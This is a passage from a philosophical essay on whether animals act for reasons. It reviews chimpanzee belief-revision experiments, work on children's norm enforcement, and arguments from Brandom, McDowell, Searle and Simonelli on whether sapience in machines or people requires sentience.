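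With these materials, an animal can also work by elimination. *Popperian Dogs* (Huber 2026) reviews an experiment in which chimpanzees watched someone put a different food in each of two boxes, then saw a person eating one of the foods. They went to the box with the other food without trial and error. However, they need not have reasoned in the way Bermúdez describes. Michael Rescorla (2009) suggests that an animal might assign probabilities to locations, so that ruling out one location makes the others more likely. On either account, the animal draws a conclusion from evidence without using words.

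Bermúdez thinks that a creature without language can't consider whether one thought supports another, because that requires thinking about the thoughts themselves, which only sentences make possible. His chimpanzee can therefore reason about stems and termites but not about her own reasoning. He agrees with McDowell on this point.

It isn't obvious which of the three claims Bermúdez denies. *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness* (1998) tied concepts to language. If that is right, the animals he describes reason without concepts, and the reasons claim is false. But if the parts of their thoughts count as concepts, concepts don't depend on taking part in a linguistic practice.

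### Concepts by degrees

In *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), Elisabeth Camp argues that concepts can be more or less general. On her account, a thinker has concepts if she can recombine her ways of representing things into many different thoughts, and can have those thoughts when the things themselves are absent. Both abilities come in degrees.

Vervet monkeys rank low on Camp's scale. They have a different escape response for each kind of predator, but Camp (2021) points out that each representation is an independent unit, so the system's structure is "still quite thin". A vervet's alarm at an eagle has no parts that the monkey could reuse in thinking about a leopard. The chimpanzee, by contrast, prepares her stem before she can see the mound. If she can also think of using the stem at another mound, or another tool at this one, she has concepts to a considerable degree.

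Camp's theory therefore conflicts with the practice claim if the norm claim is true and whoever has concepts is under conceptual norms. It is compatible with the reasons claim, since a chimpanzee with concepts could act for reasons even if acting for reasons requires concepts. A follower of Brandom will object that recombining labels only produces more labels, but the chimpanzee does more than label the mound, because her thought of it has consequences for what she brings.

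Carl Sachs, in *Intentionality and the Myths of the Given* (2014), reserves concepts for speakers but argues for a second, bodily kind of directedness, which he calls "somatic". He takes the idea largely from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. On his account, a chimpanzee's hand and eye can be directed at a hole as something to poke a stem into. This directedness is neither a judgment about the hole nor merely an effect of it. Sachs thinks his account escapes Sellars's attack on the idea that bare sensation could justify judgments, because he doesn't use somatic awareness to justify them.

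Sachs can accept Brandom's account of assertion and inference while denying that creatures that lack them merely react to causes. But he has to explain how a person's two kinds of directedness fit together, which is close to the difficulty Boyle raised about treating reason as an extra part added to an animal.

The chimpanzee is not answerable for her choice of stem under any of these theories, since nobody can seriously ask her to defend it.

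| Philosopher | What the theory requires | Claim denied | Place of the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okrent | For reasons: goals, flexible behaviour and correction of mistakes | Reasons claim | Reacts to what is in fact a reason, which is also her own reason |
| Glock | For reasons: flexible action in the light of facts | Reasons claim | The same, without reflecting on reasons |
| Hurley | For reasons: flexible means and ends, and the possibility of error | Reasons claim | The same, perhaps only when foraging |
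| Bermúdez | For reasoning: contrary properties and causal connections | Reasons claim or practice claim, depending on what counts as a concept | Reasons from facts, but can't assess her reasoning |
| Camp | For concepts: recombination, and thought about absent things | Practice claim | Has some concepts, so a lack of them doesn't keep her from responding to a reason as a reason |
| Sachs | For animal awareness: bodily directedness | Reasons claim, if acting on such awareness is acting for a reason | More than a reaction to causes, less than a judgment |
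| McDowell | For responding to reasons as such: the ability to step back | None, if reasons must be appreciated as such | Reacts to what is in fact a reason |
| Brandom | For reasons: a place in the practice of giving and asking for them | None | Pursues a goal, while observers supply the reasons |

### Taking something to count in favour

Alvarez agrees with Glock that reasons are facts but disagrees with him about animals. She argued in 2022 that a creature responds to reasons only if it is capable of some kind of normative thinking. An animal might always do what the facts favour without grasping that they favour it. Martin Niederl replied that if animals can act on the relation between a fact and the action it favours, that relation can explain what they do.

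It is hard to say what grasping a reason as a reason involves. In *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, Niederl and Virányi (2026) say that a creature responds to a reason as a reason if it cognises a fact as favouring an act and tries to do it because of this. They don't require the creature to have the concept of favouring, since hardly any adult applies that concept when acting. On their account, it is enough that the facts attract the creature to what they favour, and that the attraction is competent and not accidental.

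This avoids Achilles' regress, but it may make the condition too easy to meet. Okrent's lion crouches when crouching would help and not otherwise, so it seems competently attracted to crouching. If that is enough, responding to a reason as a reason is little more than reacting flexibly to what is in fact a reason.

A stricter reading would require the creature to notice when a fact has stopped being a good reason even though the fact hasn't changed. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, draw a similar distinction for beliefs. They think many animals respond to evidence unreflectively, and that an animal which gave up a belief after learning that the belief's source was unreliable would be responding reflectively. The chimpanzee's second trip doesn't meet this stricter standard, because she learned only that the stem didn't fit.

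Michael Hegarty (2025), in *Practically Rational Animals*, argues that animals that individually work out new means to their ends are probably self-conscious. If he is right, inventive apes may come closer to meeting Korsgaard's requirement than she thinks, and Hurley and Okrent are wrong to think that the most inventive instrumental reasoning doesn't require self-consciousness.

### Whether the dispute is only about words

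Brandom and McDowell can accept most of what these theories say about the chimpanzee and still insist that what it does should be called something else. McDowell already grants that animals respond to what are in fact reasons. Brandom goes further in *Making It Explicit*, where he says that people who explain an animal's behaviour by its reasons supply those reasons themselves and treat the animal as if it could offer them to itself. He calls what they attribute to the animal "derivative" intentionality.

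Okrent shows that one argument this passage suggests is invalid. The argument is that actions are things for which it is appropriate to offer reasons, that offering a reason is making an assertion, and that animals therefore don't act. But when Okrent's dog drops a toy at his feet and nuzzles him, it is appropriate to offer the reason that the dog wants to play, and it would be just as appropriate if nobody ever offered it. Similarly, if being pleasant means being apt to please creatures like us, a warm breeze would still be pleasant if there were no such creatures. Brandom needs a further premise, that offering a reason is appropriate only if the agent itself acknowledged the reason. Okrent reads him as requiring explicit acknowledgement, but that can't be quite right, because Brandom insists that the most basic norms are implicit in practice.

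Part of the dispute is plainly verbal. Hurley says she could have credited animals with rudimentary concepts instead of none without changing the substance of her view. But this choice affects which of the three claims she denies. If her apes have no concepts, they are counterexamples to the reasons claim. If they have rudimentary concepts, they are no longer counterexamples to that claim, but they are counterexamples to the practice claim if the mistakes they can make are mistakes in applying those concepts.

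The question whether humans differ from other animals in degree or in kind is also unclear. Keil complains that nobody has said how a vast difference of degree differs from a difference in kind. A series of intermediate cases doesn't show that the two ends are alike, just as the existence of thinning hair doesn't show that nobody is bald. Glock says that the difference is one of degree, but he too draws a line between animals whose behaviour is flexible enough and those whose behaviour isn't.

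In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers proposes testing a dispute by dropping the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Without the words "reason" and "concept", Hurley and McDowell could agree that the chimpanzee pursues a goal, changes her means when they fail, and can't ask herself whether to follow her inclinations, which would leave little of their disagreement about her.

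Okrent's disagreement with Brandom remains after the test. If an ape's expectations have content only because people interpret her, it seems no ape was wrong about a stem before there were people. Brandom could say that those apes failed to get termites but didn't represent anything incorrectly. But it is easier to understand why an ape would fetch a thinner stem if she had expected the first one to fit and found that it didn't.

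Even where they agree, Hurley and McDowell assume that apes can't check their inclinations against what they know. A chimpanzee who passed over a tool that looked right, because she had learned that its looks were misleading, would be making such a check.

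## Experiments with apes, other animals and young children

In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested whether chimpanzees change their minds only when the evidence calls for it. The chimpanzees chose between two boxes, got another clue about where food was hidden, and then chose again.

### Weak and strong clues

In the first experiment, a chimpanzee heard something rattle when the experimenter shook one of two boxes, and then chose a box. The experimenter then turned the other box to reveal food behind a glass pane, and the chimpanzee chose again. In other trials she saw the food first and heard the rattle second. Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) reproduces the paper's description of the procedure, which included some trials with no second clue. In those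 trials, the chimpanzee got whatever was in the box she chose first. She couldn't tell in advance which choice would count, so she had reason to take both seriously.

The researchers compared these choices with a formal model of rational belief revision, which Projeto GAP describes as Bayesian. In a Bayesian model, the strength of a clue is how many times likelier it is if the food is in one box than if it is in the other. To take invented numbers, suppose that the food is equally likely to be in box A or box B, that a rattle from A is 3 times likelier if the food is in A, and that a glimpse of food in B is 30 times likelier if the food is in B. After both clues,

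odds of A against B = 1 × 3 × 1/30 = 1/10

A rational chimpanzee ends up choosing B whichever clue comes first. She changes her mind if the rattle came first and keeps to her choice if the glimpse came first.

The chimpanzees largely behaved this way. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, seems to describe the same experiment, with 15 animals. The chimpanzees changed boxes much more often when the stronger clue came second (p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a thousand such experiments). A second experiment used traces of food as the weak clue and the rattle of a capsule of peanuts as the strong one, with the same result. According to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025), rational choices were two or three times as common as irrational ones.

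An ape that always followed the latest clue would have changed boxes in both orders, and one that always stuck with its first choice would have changed in neither. The results rule out both explanations, but not a fixed ranking of clues, with visible food at the top, rattles in the middle and crumbs at the bottom. An ape that went to the box with the most exciting clue would have passed both experiments. Jan Engelmann, the paper's senior author, accepts that they don't settle the matter. "You can revise your beliefs without really thinking about the evidence," he says in Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence*.

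The third experiment had three boxes, with strong evidence for one, weak evidence for another and none for the last. The experimenters removed the box with strong evidence before the chimpanzees could choose, and most of them chose the box with weak evidence. So they hadn't attended only to the best clue, but they would also have chosen this way if they were following a fixed ranking of the clues.

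In the fourth experiment, the chimpanzees had a weak clue for one box and a strong clue for the other, and then received a second weak clue. They heard either the experimenter rattle the same box again or another piece of food drop into it. They changed their minds more often after hearing the food drop. A good reasoner would do the same, since a repeated rattle adds no evidence. But animals also lose interest in repeated noises, and a box that may contain two pieces of food is more worth opening than a box that may contain one.

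### When a clue loses its force

The fifth experiment is the most important for the dispute about reasons. It used undermining defeaters, which weaken the support for a belief without supporting any alternative. According to the conference abstract, 22 chimpanzees first chose a box because it appeared to contain food when seen through blurry glass, or because it rattled. The experimenter then revealed the source of the clue, which was a picture of an apple glued to a screen in the visual version and a stone in the auditory version. For comparison, some trials revealed a clear screen with no picture, or a leaf, which could hardly have made the noise. The chimpanzees switched boxes more often after seeing the picture or the stone than in the comparison trials (p < 0.001), and the effect was about equally strong in both versions.

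Ranking clues by how exciting they are doesn't explain this well. An ape drawn to anything that looks like food should have stayed with the picture of the apple. An ape that gave up on a box whenever something other than the reward turned up in it should have switched after the leaf as well as after the stone.

In the Bayesian model, the stone reduces the strength of the rattle as evidence from 3 to 1, because a box with a stone in it rattles whether or not it also contains food. If any evidence favours the other box, the chimpanzee should now switch. The box did rattle, but the rattle is no longer a good reason to choose it. Noticing such a change was the stricter test for responding to a reason as a reason. Cathal O'Madagain, a cognitive scientist who was not involved in the study, told Live Science that the fifth experiment shows a kind of rationality that the first two don't.

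Because the design used only two boxes, losing confidence in one is hard to distinguish from gaining confidence in the other. A chimpanzee who saw the stone might also have concluded that the box held a stone instead of food. In that case, the stone would be ordinary evidence against her belief rather than an undermining defeater.

A deeper doubt is whether the chimpanzee was thinking about her evidence. Engelmann (2025) concludes that chimpanzees represent the "evidential relation", which he describes as the causal connection between evidence and hypothesis. But an ape can realise that the stone made the noise without thinking of the noise as evidence. McDowell could say that she has learned more about the box without examining her reasons for choosing it.

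This reply proves less than McDowell needs. Suppose a man hears creaking upstairs, finds a loose shutter, and stops worrying about burglars. He too is probably thinking about the shutter and not about his evidence, but he has plainly given up a reason for worrying. McDowell can add that the man, unlike the chimpanzee, could go on to ask whether the creaking had ever been a good reason. But the difference then depends on an ability the man didn't use, as it did with the woman who saw the van.

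Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal cognition and wasn't involved in the research, agrees with Engelmann that the chimpanzees reflect in some way. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, he is agnostic about what their reflection contains, because it is unclear how an animal without language could represent a belief such as "I hear rattling, so there's probably an apple in the box".

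### Stopping to look again

The experimenter raised the doubts for the chimpanzees with the stone, but McDowell's idea of stepping back suggests something more active. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* (2022), O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues came closer to testing that with 18 great apes, 64 three-year-olds and 66 five-year-olds.

Each participant looked through the windows of two boxes and chose the one with the bigger reward. The experimenter then turned the boxes to show a second view. In some trials, lenses made the smaller reward look like the bigger one. Before choosing again, participants could look into the boxes from above, and they did so more often when the two views conflicted (p < 0.0001). This effect seems to have come from the apes and the five-year-olds, since the three-year-olds looked slightly more often when the views agreed. However,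 the groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to conflict.

The apes may have forgotten the first view and merely reacted to the second. O'Madagain and colleagues reply that participants facing a conflict were more likely to look first into the box that the second view counted against. This is some evidence that they remembered the first view, but an ape that simply went back to the box it had already picked would do the same.

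Peter Carruthers and J. Brendan Ritchie have suggested another explanation for experiments like this. Conflicting information makes an animal hesitate, and the animal learns to look around whenever it hesitates, without knowing that it is unsure. O'Madagain and colleagues object that the apes didn't search at random but looked exactly where the answer was. This isn't a strong objection, because the researchers had begun with trials that could be solved only by looking into the boxes, and had excluded anyone who didn't look. A habit formed in those trials would also be directed at the boxes.

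In a second study, 17 apes and 114 children saw a reward go into one box. A partner then chose the other box, because a trick had made the reward appear to be there. This time children of both ages looked again, while the apes seem to have ignored the disagreement. Across both studies, the apes responded more to conflicting views than to a conflicting partner (p = 0.037), and the three-year-olds did the opposite (p < 0.001). The apes had noticed what their partners did, since they followed a partner's choice 63% of the time when they had no information of their own.

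Davidson thought that the idea of being wrong comes from disagreeing with someone else. The three-year-olds fit his theory quite well, since their doubts about what they had seen came from another child's opinion before they came from conflicting sights. The apes are a problem for it because what they saw seems to have made them doubtful, without any influence from other apes' opinions.

*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports that chimpanzees take account of others in some circumstances. Twenty-two chimpanzees chose a box with or without evidence, and then a competitor chose the other box, also with or without evidence. The chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did (p = 0.043). This needn't conflict with the earlier result, because O'Madagain's apes had always seen where the food went. But a chimpanzee who ignored the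 competitor would also abandon a choice more readily if it was a guess than if it was based on something she had seen. To show that the competitor's evidence mattered, one would have to vary it while keeping the chimpanzee's own evidence the same.

### Guesses and inferences

Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, had nine zoo chimpanzees choose between two cups, one of which hid a grape. The experimenter then replaced the cup they had not chosen with half a grape and let them choose again. Averaged across animals, they took the half grape in 11% of trials if they had seen where the whole grape went, and in 53% if a screen had hidden this from them.

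Brian Leahy and Susan Carey had proposed that animals imagine just one possibility and then treat it as fact. Such an animal would be as sure of a guess as of something it had seen, so it would have no reason to trade more often after guessing. A second experiment counts against the possibility that the screen itself had become a signal to play safe. In that experiment a screen always hid the grape, and the chimpanzees still traded more often with two cups behind it than with one (p = 0.011).

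The animals could have chosen this way without recognising that they might be wrong. A guess between two cups yields half a grape on average (½ × 1 + ½ × 0), so an animal that only wanted as much grape as possible would be indifferent between the guess and the half grape. The average of 53% is close to what indifference would predict, though individuals ranged from 8% to 92%. Such an animal would need to treat the two cups as equally likely, but it wouldn't need the thought that one of its own beliefs could be false. Davidson's second premise, that believers have the concept of belief, is about that thought.

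Jones and Call then showed the chimpanzees what was under the cup they had rejected. If the grape was there, their own cup had to be empty. The first attempt found no significant difference overall, although one chimpanzee, Velu, chose correctly in all 24 trials. The half grape had appeared where the rejected cup had stood, so the researchers put it somewhere else in the next experiment. Nine chimpanzees then took the half grape in about 13% of trials when the rejected cup had been empty and 71% when it had held the grape. Jones and Call conclude that the inference "A or B, not A, therefore B" doesn't require language. They add that the chimpanzees may only have been adjusting probabilities, as Rescorla suggested of animals that choose by elimination.

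Apes may also pass cup tests just by avoiding a cup they have seen is empty. In *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring*, Schubiger, Fichtel and Mulcahy (2026) designed a task without empty containers. Covers hid the middles of two breadsticks, one whole and one with a gap. The experimenter slid one end of each breadstick back and forth, which also moved the far end of the whole one but not of the broken one.

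Only one of 12 apes reliably chose the whole breadstick, and only two did so when they could choose without a delay. When the researchers then stopped rewarding the apes for choosing the broken one, three of nine passed. Four of eight passed after a demonstration with the covers raised. These are poor results for a fairly simple inference. But in the ninth experiment, the experimenter took a loose middle piece from under one cover, showed it to the apes and put it back. All eight remaining apes then reliably chose the other breadstick.

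She had touched only the broken breadstick, so the apes could have learned to avoid whatever she touched. But that rule would also have worked when she pushed the end of the broken breadstick, and three of the eight apes failed that version. A bigger problem is that they had already had more than 250 trials with breadsticks. Their late successes may have depended on all that practice, though their early failures don't show that apes can't make such inferences.

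### Learning whom to trust

Melis and Monsó had suggested looking for animals that give up a belief when they learn that its source is unreliable. Melis and several psychologists tried this with 36 two-year-old children, 39 pet dogs and 21 pigs in *Nonverbal Rationality?* (Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues, 2025).

Two people indicated which of two screens hid a toy or some food. One was always right, and the other was right only half the time. They signalled first by crouching behind a screen, later by lifting a container above it, and finally by making a sound come from behind it. A dog that has learned to ignore the unreliable person's crouching may have learned only that this signal is no use, but if it also distrusts her the first time she lifts a container, it has drawn a conclusion about her.

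The dogs, pigs and children followed the reliable and unreliable person equally often, and did not hesitate longer over the unreliable one. In later tests that set the two people against each other, subjects chose the reliable one 49.78% of the time. All three groups followed both people less as the experiment went on, and the children's trust fell the most. The dogs still followed about 91% of signals on average, compared with 58% for the pigs.

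Blakey and colleagues think that some subjects may have concluded that neither person could be trusted. That would be a response to an undermining defeater, though unfair to the reliable person. The subjects may equally have become unsure what to do, without concluding anything about either person. The later signals were also harder to see, but the researchers doubt that this explains the decline, since it was steepest in the children, who should be best at reading such signals.

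These results don't contradict those with the stone and the picture. The chimpanzees saw directly what was wrong with their clue, whereas these subjects had to work out that a person was unreliable from eight misleading trials scattered among many others. Blakey and colleagues didn't test adults, so nobody knows how hard the task is. The two-year-olds had already begun to talk but did no better than the dogs and pigs, which makes it less likely that the animals failed because they lack language. An earlier study that Blakey and colleagues discuss found that by the age of four or five, children do revise a belief when they learn that their reason for it was bad.

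In 1988, Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth reported more selective distrust among wild vervet monkeys. They repeatedly played a recording of the call one monkey gave when another group approached, though no group was approaching. Listeners stopped reacting, and then also ignored a different-sounding call from the same monkey with much the same meaning. Their distrust didn't extend to other callers, or to calls about other things. They may only have become bored with that monkey on that subject, but they must at least have connected two unlike sounds by what they were about.

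### Correcting others and giving them reasons

Two-year-olds already object when someone breaks a rule. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game. A puppet then asked to join in and made a mistake. In other trials, it made the same movements in a context where they weren't a mistake. Children of both ages protested or corrected the puppet more when its action was a mistake, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly.

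Since the movements were identical, the children were distinguishing breaking a rule from departing from a regularity, not merely reacting to something odd. Regularism can't explain this distinction. Children also make it very readily. Marco Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) found that three-year-olds would enforce a way of doing something after watching an adult do it confidently, without any teaching or talk of what one should do. This suggests that young children also see rules where there are none.

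Children begin giving one another reasons at about the same age. Bahar Köymen and Tomasello review the evidence in *The Early Ontogeny of Reason Giving* (2020). In one experiment, pairs of three- and five-year-olds had to agree where to put things in a toy zoo, and they justified their suggestions to each other. Preschoolers also take account of what their partner already knows when they justify a suggestion, which would be hard to do if they were only imitating adults who say "because".

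So children protest and give reasons before they reliably recheck when what they see conflicts. O'Madagain and colleagues found clear evidence of this rechecking only in the older group. Brandom's followers can take this order as a sign that people learn to examine their own reasons by first dealing with other people's. That may well be how humans learn it, but apes recheck conflicting sights without having discussed reasons with anyone, so it can't be the only way to acquire that ability.

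### Whether chimpanzees have norms

Wild chimpanzees share food, punish thieves and have local customs, but there is little evidence that they enforce rules on behalf of others. In *No Third-Party Punishment in Chimpanzees* (2012), Katrin Riedl and colleagues let chimpanzees collapse a platform to make a thief lose the food it had taken. Dominant animals did this when the food was their own, but not when it had belonged to another chimpanzee, even a relative. They apparently minded being robbed, but showed no sign of thinking that stealing was wrong.

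Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues (2015) found somewhat better evidence for norms when they showed chimpanzees films of unfamiliar chimpanzees attacking an infant. The viewers watched these films far longer than films of adults fighting or of chimpanzees hunting a monkey, so perhaps they expected infants to be safe. But the infant films didn't generally agitate them more, and an animal can be surprised by something without disapproving of it.

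Customs alone are weaker evidence still. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues (2014) described a group of chimpanzees in Zambia in which one female began wearing a blade of grass in her ear and most of the others copied her. The group doesn't seem to have minded those who didn't. The philosophers Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews (2022) define a norm broadly, as a pattern of conformity that a community maintains by any means. Chimpanzees could have norms in this sense without thinking about rules. Brandom could accept that and still deny that such norms are enough for concepts.

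### Where the results fall on the ladder

The discussion of the chimpanzee and her stem distinguished four levels, from lowest to highest: reacting to causes, reacting to what is in fact a reason, responding to a reason as a reason, and being answerable to reasons. The table gives the highest level that each result supports.

| Study | Subjects | Highest rung supported | Simpler explanation still open |
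|---|---|---|---|
| Schleihauf and colleagues, first four experiments | 15 to 23 chimpanzees in each | Second | A fixed ranking of clues, or loss of interest in a repeated one |
| Schleihauf and colleagues, fifth experiment | 22 chimpanzees | Third | Thinking about what made the noise, not about evidence |
| O'Madagain and colleagues, conflicting views | 18 apes, 130 children | Third, less securely | A habit of looking into boxes when hesitating |
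| Jones and Call | 12 chimpanzees over four experiments | Second | Adjusting probabilities |
| Schubiger and colleagues | 7 chimpanzees, 5 orangutans | Second | Rules learned over many trials |
| Blakey and colleagues | 36 children, 39 dogs, 21 pigs | Second | General uncertainty |
| Rakoczy and colleagues | Two- and three-year-olds | Third, with the beginnings of the fourth | Enforcing what an adult seems to want |

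The fifth experiment belongs on the third rung only if Niederl and Virányi are right that this rung doesn't require the concept of favouring. McDowell's requirement is stronger, and no single experiment shows an animal meeting it. The chimpanzees with the stone saw that a reason had failed but didn't look for the flaw. The apes with the lenses did look, but may have done so out of habit. An ape that heard a rattle and, without prompting, checked for stones before choosing would be a much harder case for McDowell.

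None of this bears on whether an animal is answerable. A chimpanzee who picks the wrong box goes without food, but the experimenter has no complaint against her. Better experiments wouldn't change that, because answerability depends on what others can properly demand, and experiments measure only what animals do. At most, researchers could find animals that regularly make such demands of one another and meet them. The chimpanzees who punished a thief gave it no chance to explain itself. The vervets stopped heeding an unreliable caller, much as Ann might have stopped taking Ben's word about the coat. But Ben could have regained her trust by giving her a reason, which the monkey had no way of doing.

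The psychologist Hanna Schleihauf draws the line between humans and chimpanzees where Brandom does. "We give and ask for reasons," she told Scientific American when explaining what makes humans special, nearly repeating Brandom's words. Her own experiments are among the best evidence that an animal can respond to reasons without giving or asking for them.

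## Whether conceptual understanding requires feeling

Apes, dogs and pigs feel things but can't talk. A machine might be able to make and defend claims without any awareness, which would make it sapient but not sentient. Brandom (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, treats artificial intelligence as the claim about sapience that a computer could in principle do whatever it takes to say something and mean it. He connects this claim with functionalism, which defines a mental state by its role in a larger system, much as engineers define a valve by what it does. Valves in hearts, water pipes and electronic circuits need not share any physical property that distinguishes them from other things. If beliefs are also defined by their role, a computer could have them.

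Brandom thinks functionalism suits belief better than it suits pain or the sensation of red. Suppose a robot has a state that makes it pull its arm away from a hot stove and avoid the stove afterwards. This state does much of what pain does, but someone can still sensibly ask whether the stove hurts the robot. Now suppose another state leads the robot to say the stove is hot, to infer that butter would melt on it, and to withdraw the claim when a thermometer shows that the stove is cold. It is less clear what more someone would be asking if she asked whether the robot really believed the stove was hot.

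If nothing could believe without feeling, we would have to explain how a computer can feel before we could explain how it believes anything, just as we would with pain. Much of the case for artificial intelligence therefore depends on sapience being possible without sentience.

John Searle's Chinese Room (1980) is the best-known argument against the possibility of understanding without feeling. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages with Chinese symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, in *Understanding without Consciousness*, object that Searle confused meaning with the conscious experience of meaning. They point out that Évariste Galois's mathematical idea of a group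 had consequences that neither he nor anyone else had thought of when he introduced it. That is true, but it shows only that meanings can extend beyond what anyone is aware of, whereas Searle was asking what it takes to understand them.

Brandom agrees with Searle that a simulation is usually not the real thing, since a computer model of a forest fire doesn't burn anything. He also thinks that people who make an exception for thinking, because they believe thinking just is manipulating symbols, rely on a controversial theory. But he sees no point in denying that something is really talking if nobody can tell it from a person in conversation, however long and varied. This seems to commit him to saying that if Searle's room could keep up its side of any conversation, the room as a whole would be talking, even though the man inside wouldn't be.

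### Knowing what to ignore

Brandom nevertheless doubts that a program could produce sapience, for reasons unrelated to feeling. A pupil who can multiply and subtract can do long division by combining those skills in a fixed procedure. Brandom asks whether a program could build the ability to talk by similarly combining abilities that creatures without language could have.

For Brandom, the obstacle is the revision of beliefs. Jerry Fodor invented the word "fridgeon" for any particle that exists while his fridge is on. Whenever the fridge starts, every floor in the world comes to consist of fridgeons. A woman about to walk across a room has to ignore this and countless similar facts. She can't put them on a list of things that never matter, because some inference could depend on any of them, for example if she had a bet with Fodor. She has to distinguish what matters from what doesn't for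 each inference. Brandom argues that only speakers can do this, because nobody can ignore what they can't attend to, and only speakers can attend to fridgeons. He therefore sees no reason to expect that a program could assemble this skill from the abilities of animals.

Brandom doesn't claim that this argument is conclusive, and it may be weaker than he thinks. A dog needs no special skill to ignore fridgeons. Perhaps speakers mostly don't need one either, because they consider only what their situation brings to mind. Brandom also accepts that abilities can arise through training even when no procedure could build them out of simpler ones. He thinks this is how children learn to talk, and his argument doesn't show that a machine couldn't learn that way too.

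Feeling may be what lets people ignore so much. Ronald de Sousa suggested in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that emotions limit what a person takes into account. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Antonio Damasio describes a patient with damage to the front of the brain and unusually flat emotions. Damasio offered him two dates for his next appointment. The man spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each, including his other engagements and the likely weather, and then accepted the date Damasio suggested.

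This is some evidence that people need emotions to make decisions sensibly. But the man understood the choice and gave more reasons than necessary. A machine probably wouldn't need emotions to avoid his problem, since a programmer could limit how long it deliberates.

### A blind woman's concept of red

A better argument that sapience needs sentience starts from observation. When Ann looked at the coat in the bar and said it was scarlet, she went from perceiving it to describing it. If nobody could do this, it would be hard to say what connected talk about colours to the colours themselves.

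Even so, such moves may not require awareness. Some people with damage to the visual cortex have blindsight: they say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess correctly what is there far more often than chance would predict. Ned Block (1995) imagined a "superblindsighter" who learns to trust such guesses and finds herself knowing, without any visual experience, that there is an X in front of her. On Brandom's account she could make observation reports, since she responds reliably and understands what she says. McDowell would deny that she sees the X. She is conscious in other ways, but her case suggests that a machine might need only a camera, and no visual experience, to make observations.

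In *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist*, Simonelli (2023) defends the more radical view that we can explain what "red" means without any rules about perception. Most readers take Brandom to include rules such as "anyone who sees a red ball is entitled to say that it is red". Simonelli objects that this rule uses the concept of red, which an inferentialist is supposed to explain. He proposes using only rules that relate sentences to other sentences, a position called hyper-inferentialism, and argues that Brandom held it all along.

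A speaker who has been blind from birth is a good test of this proposal. Suppose that Ann's friend Dora is such a speaker, and that a Braille label has told her that the coat is red. She wants to know whether Ann can see that it is. Simonelli's rules, slightly simplified, allow her to reason as follows:

1. The coat is red, the lighting is good, and the coat is in front of Ann. So Ann is positioned to see that it is red.
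2. Ann is positioned to see that it is red, and she is a capable perceiver of colours. So Ann sees that it is red.
3. Ann sees that it is red. So Ann knows that it is red, and is entitled to say so.

If Dora learns that the bar has green lighting, she can no longer take the first step. She also knows that she would not see the coat's colour even in perfect light, because she can't perceive colours. Her reasoning relates claims only to other claims, but it includes a good deal about how "red" is connected with sight.

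Blind people seem to understand some facts about colour. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman's *Language and Experience* (1985) describes a blind child, Kelli, who understood before she started school that physical objects have colours, that ideas don't, and that she had to ask sighted people what colour something was. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues (2021) compared adults blind from birth with sighted adults. The blind participants agreed less often about the colours of particular things. But they made much the same judgments as the sighted participants about whether two things of one kind were likely to share a colour, even when the things were invented, and they gave similar explanations.

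So Dora has some concept of red. If she says that the coat is green, she contradicts Ann, and Ann can ask her for a reason. Still, she seems to lack something. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), David Chalmers considers beings whose only contact with the world is through language. He concludes that a lack of senses limits thought without ruling it out, and that such a being wouldn't understand a colour word in the fully sensory way that someone with colour vision does. Similarly, Frank Jackson (1982) imagines Mary, a scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour vision in a black-and-white room. She seems to learn something new when she first sees a ripe tomato. If she does, Dora lacks that knowledge too. But Dora can judge, infer and give reasons without it, and sapience consists in those abilities.

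Dora's case doesn't show that someone could have concepts with no senses. She can report that the coat is rough or that the bar is noisy, so her talk as a whole is connected with her surroundings, even though her colour words aren't directly. Even if, for each concept, some speaker could have it without the matching sense, it wouldn't follow that a speaker could have concepts while lacking every sense.

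She also depends on people who can see. Simonelli separates what "red" means from why English has a word with that meaning. He explains the first by rules relating sentences, but says that an explanation of the second will involve things outside language, such as light waves and brain states. This division is sensible, but it makes his conclusion more modest than it first appears, because it leaves open whether a community in which nobody had ever perceived anything could have established rules for "red".

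Suppose someone exchanged "red" and "green" throughout the rules of inference, and did the same with every related pair of words, such as "scarlet" and "emerald" or "tomato" and "lettuce". The pattern of permitted inferences might stay the same, and it is hard to see what in the pattern alone would make "red" the word for red. Simonelli can reply that people's responses to coloured things explain why the word has its place in the pattern, but a critic will say that those responses are part of what gives the word its meaning.

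McDowell avoids this problem because he thinks it is a mistake to try, as inferentialists do, to explain concepts like red from the outside. If he is right, the rule about seeing red balls isn't objectionably circular, since nobody should have expected it to explain "red" to someone who lacked the concept. Simonelli accepts this as a possible position and says only that it isn't inferentialism.

Simonelli gives a good account of how a speaker can understand what she can't perceive. His 2026 paper in the *Asian Journal of Philosophy* is titled *Sapience without sentience*, but Dora's case can't settle whether that is possible, because she is sentient. She also cares whether she is right about the coat, and some philosophers think this concern matters more than her eyesight.

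### Whether anything has to matter

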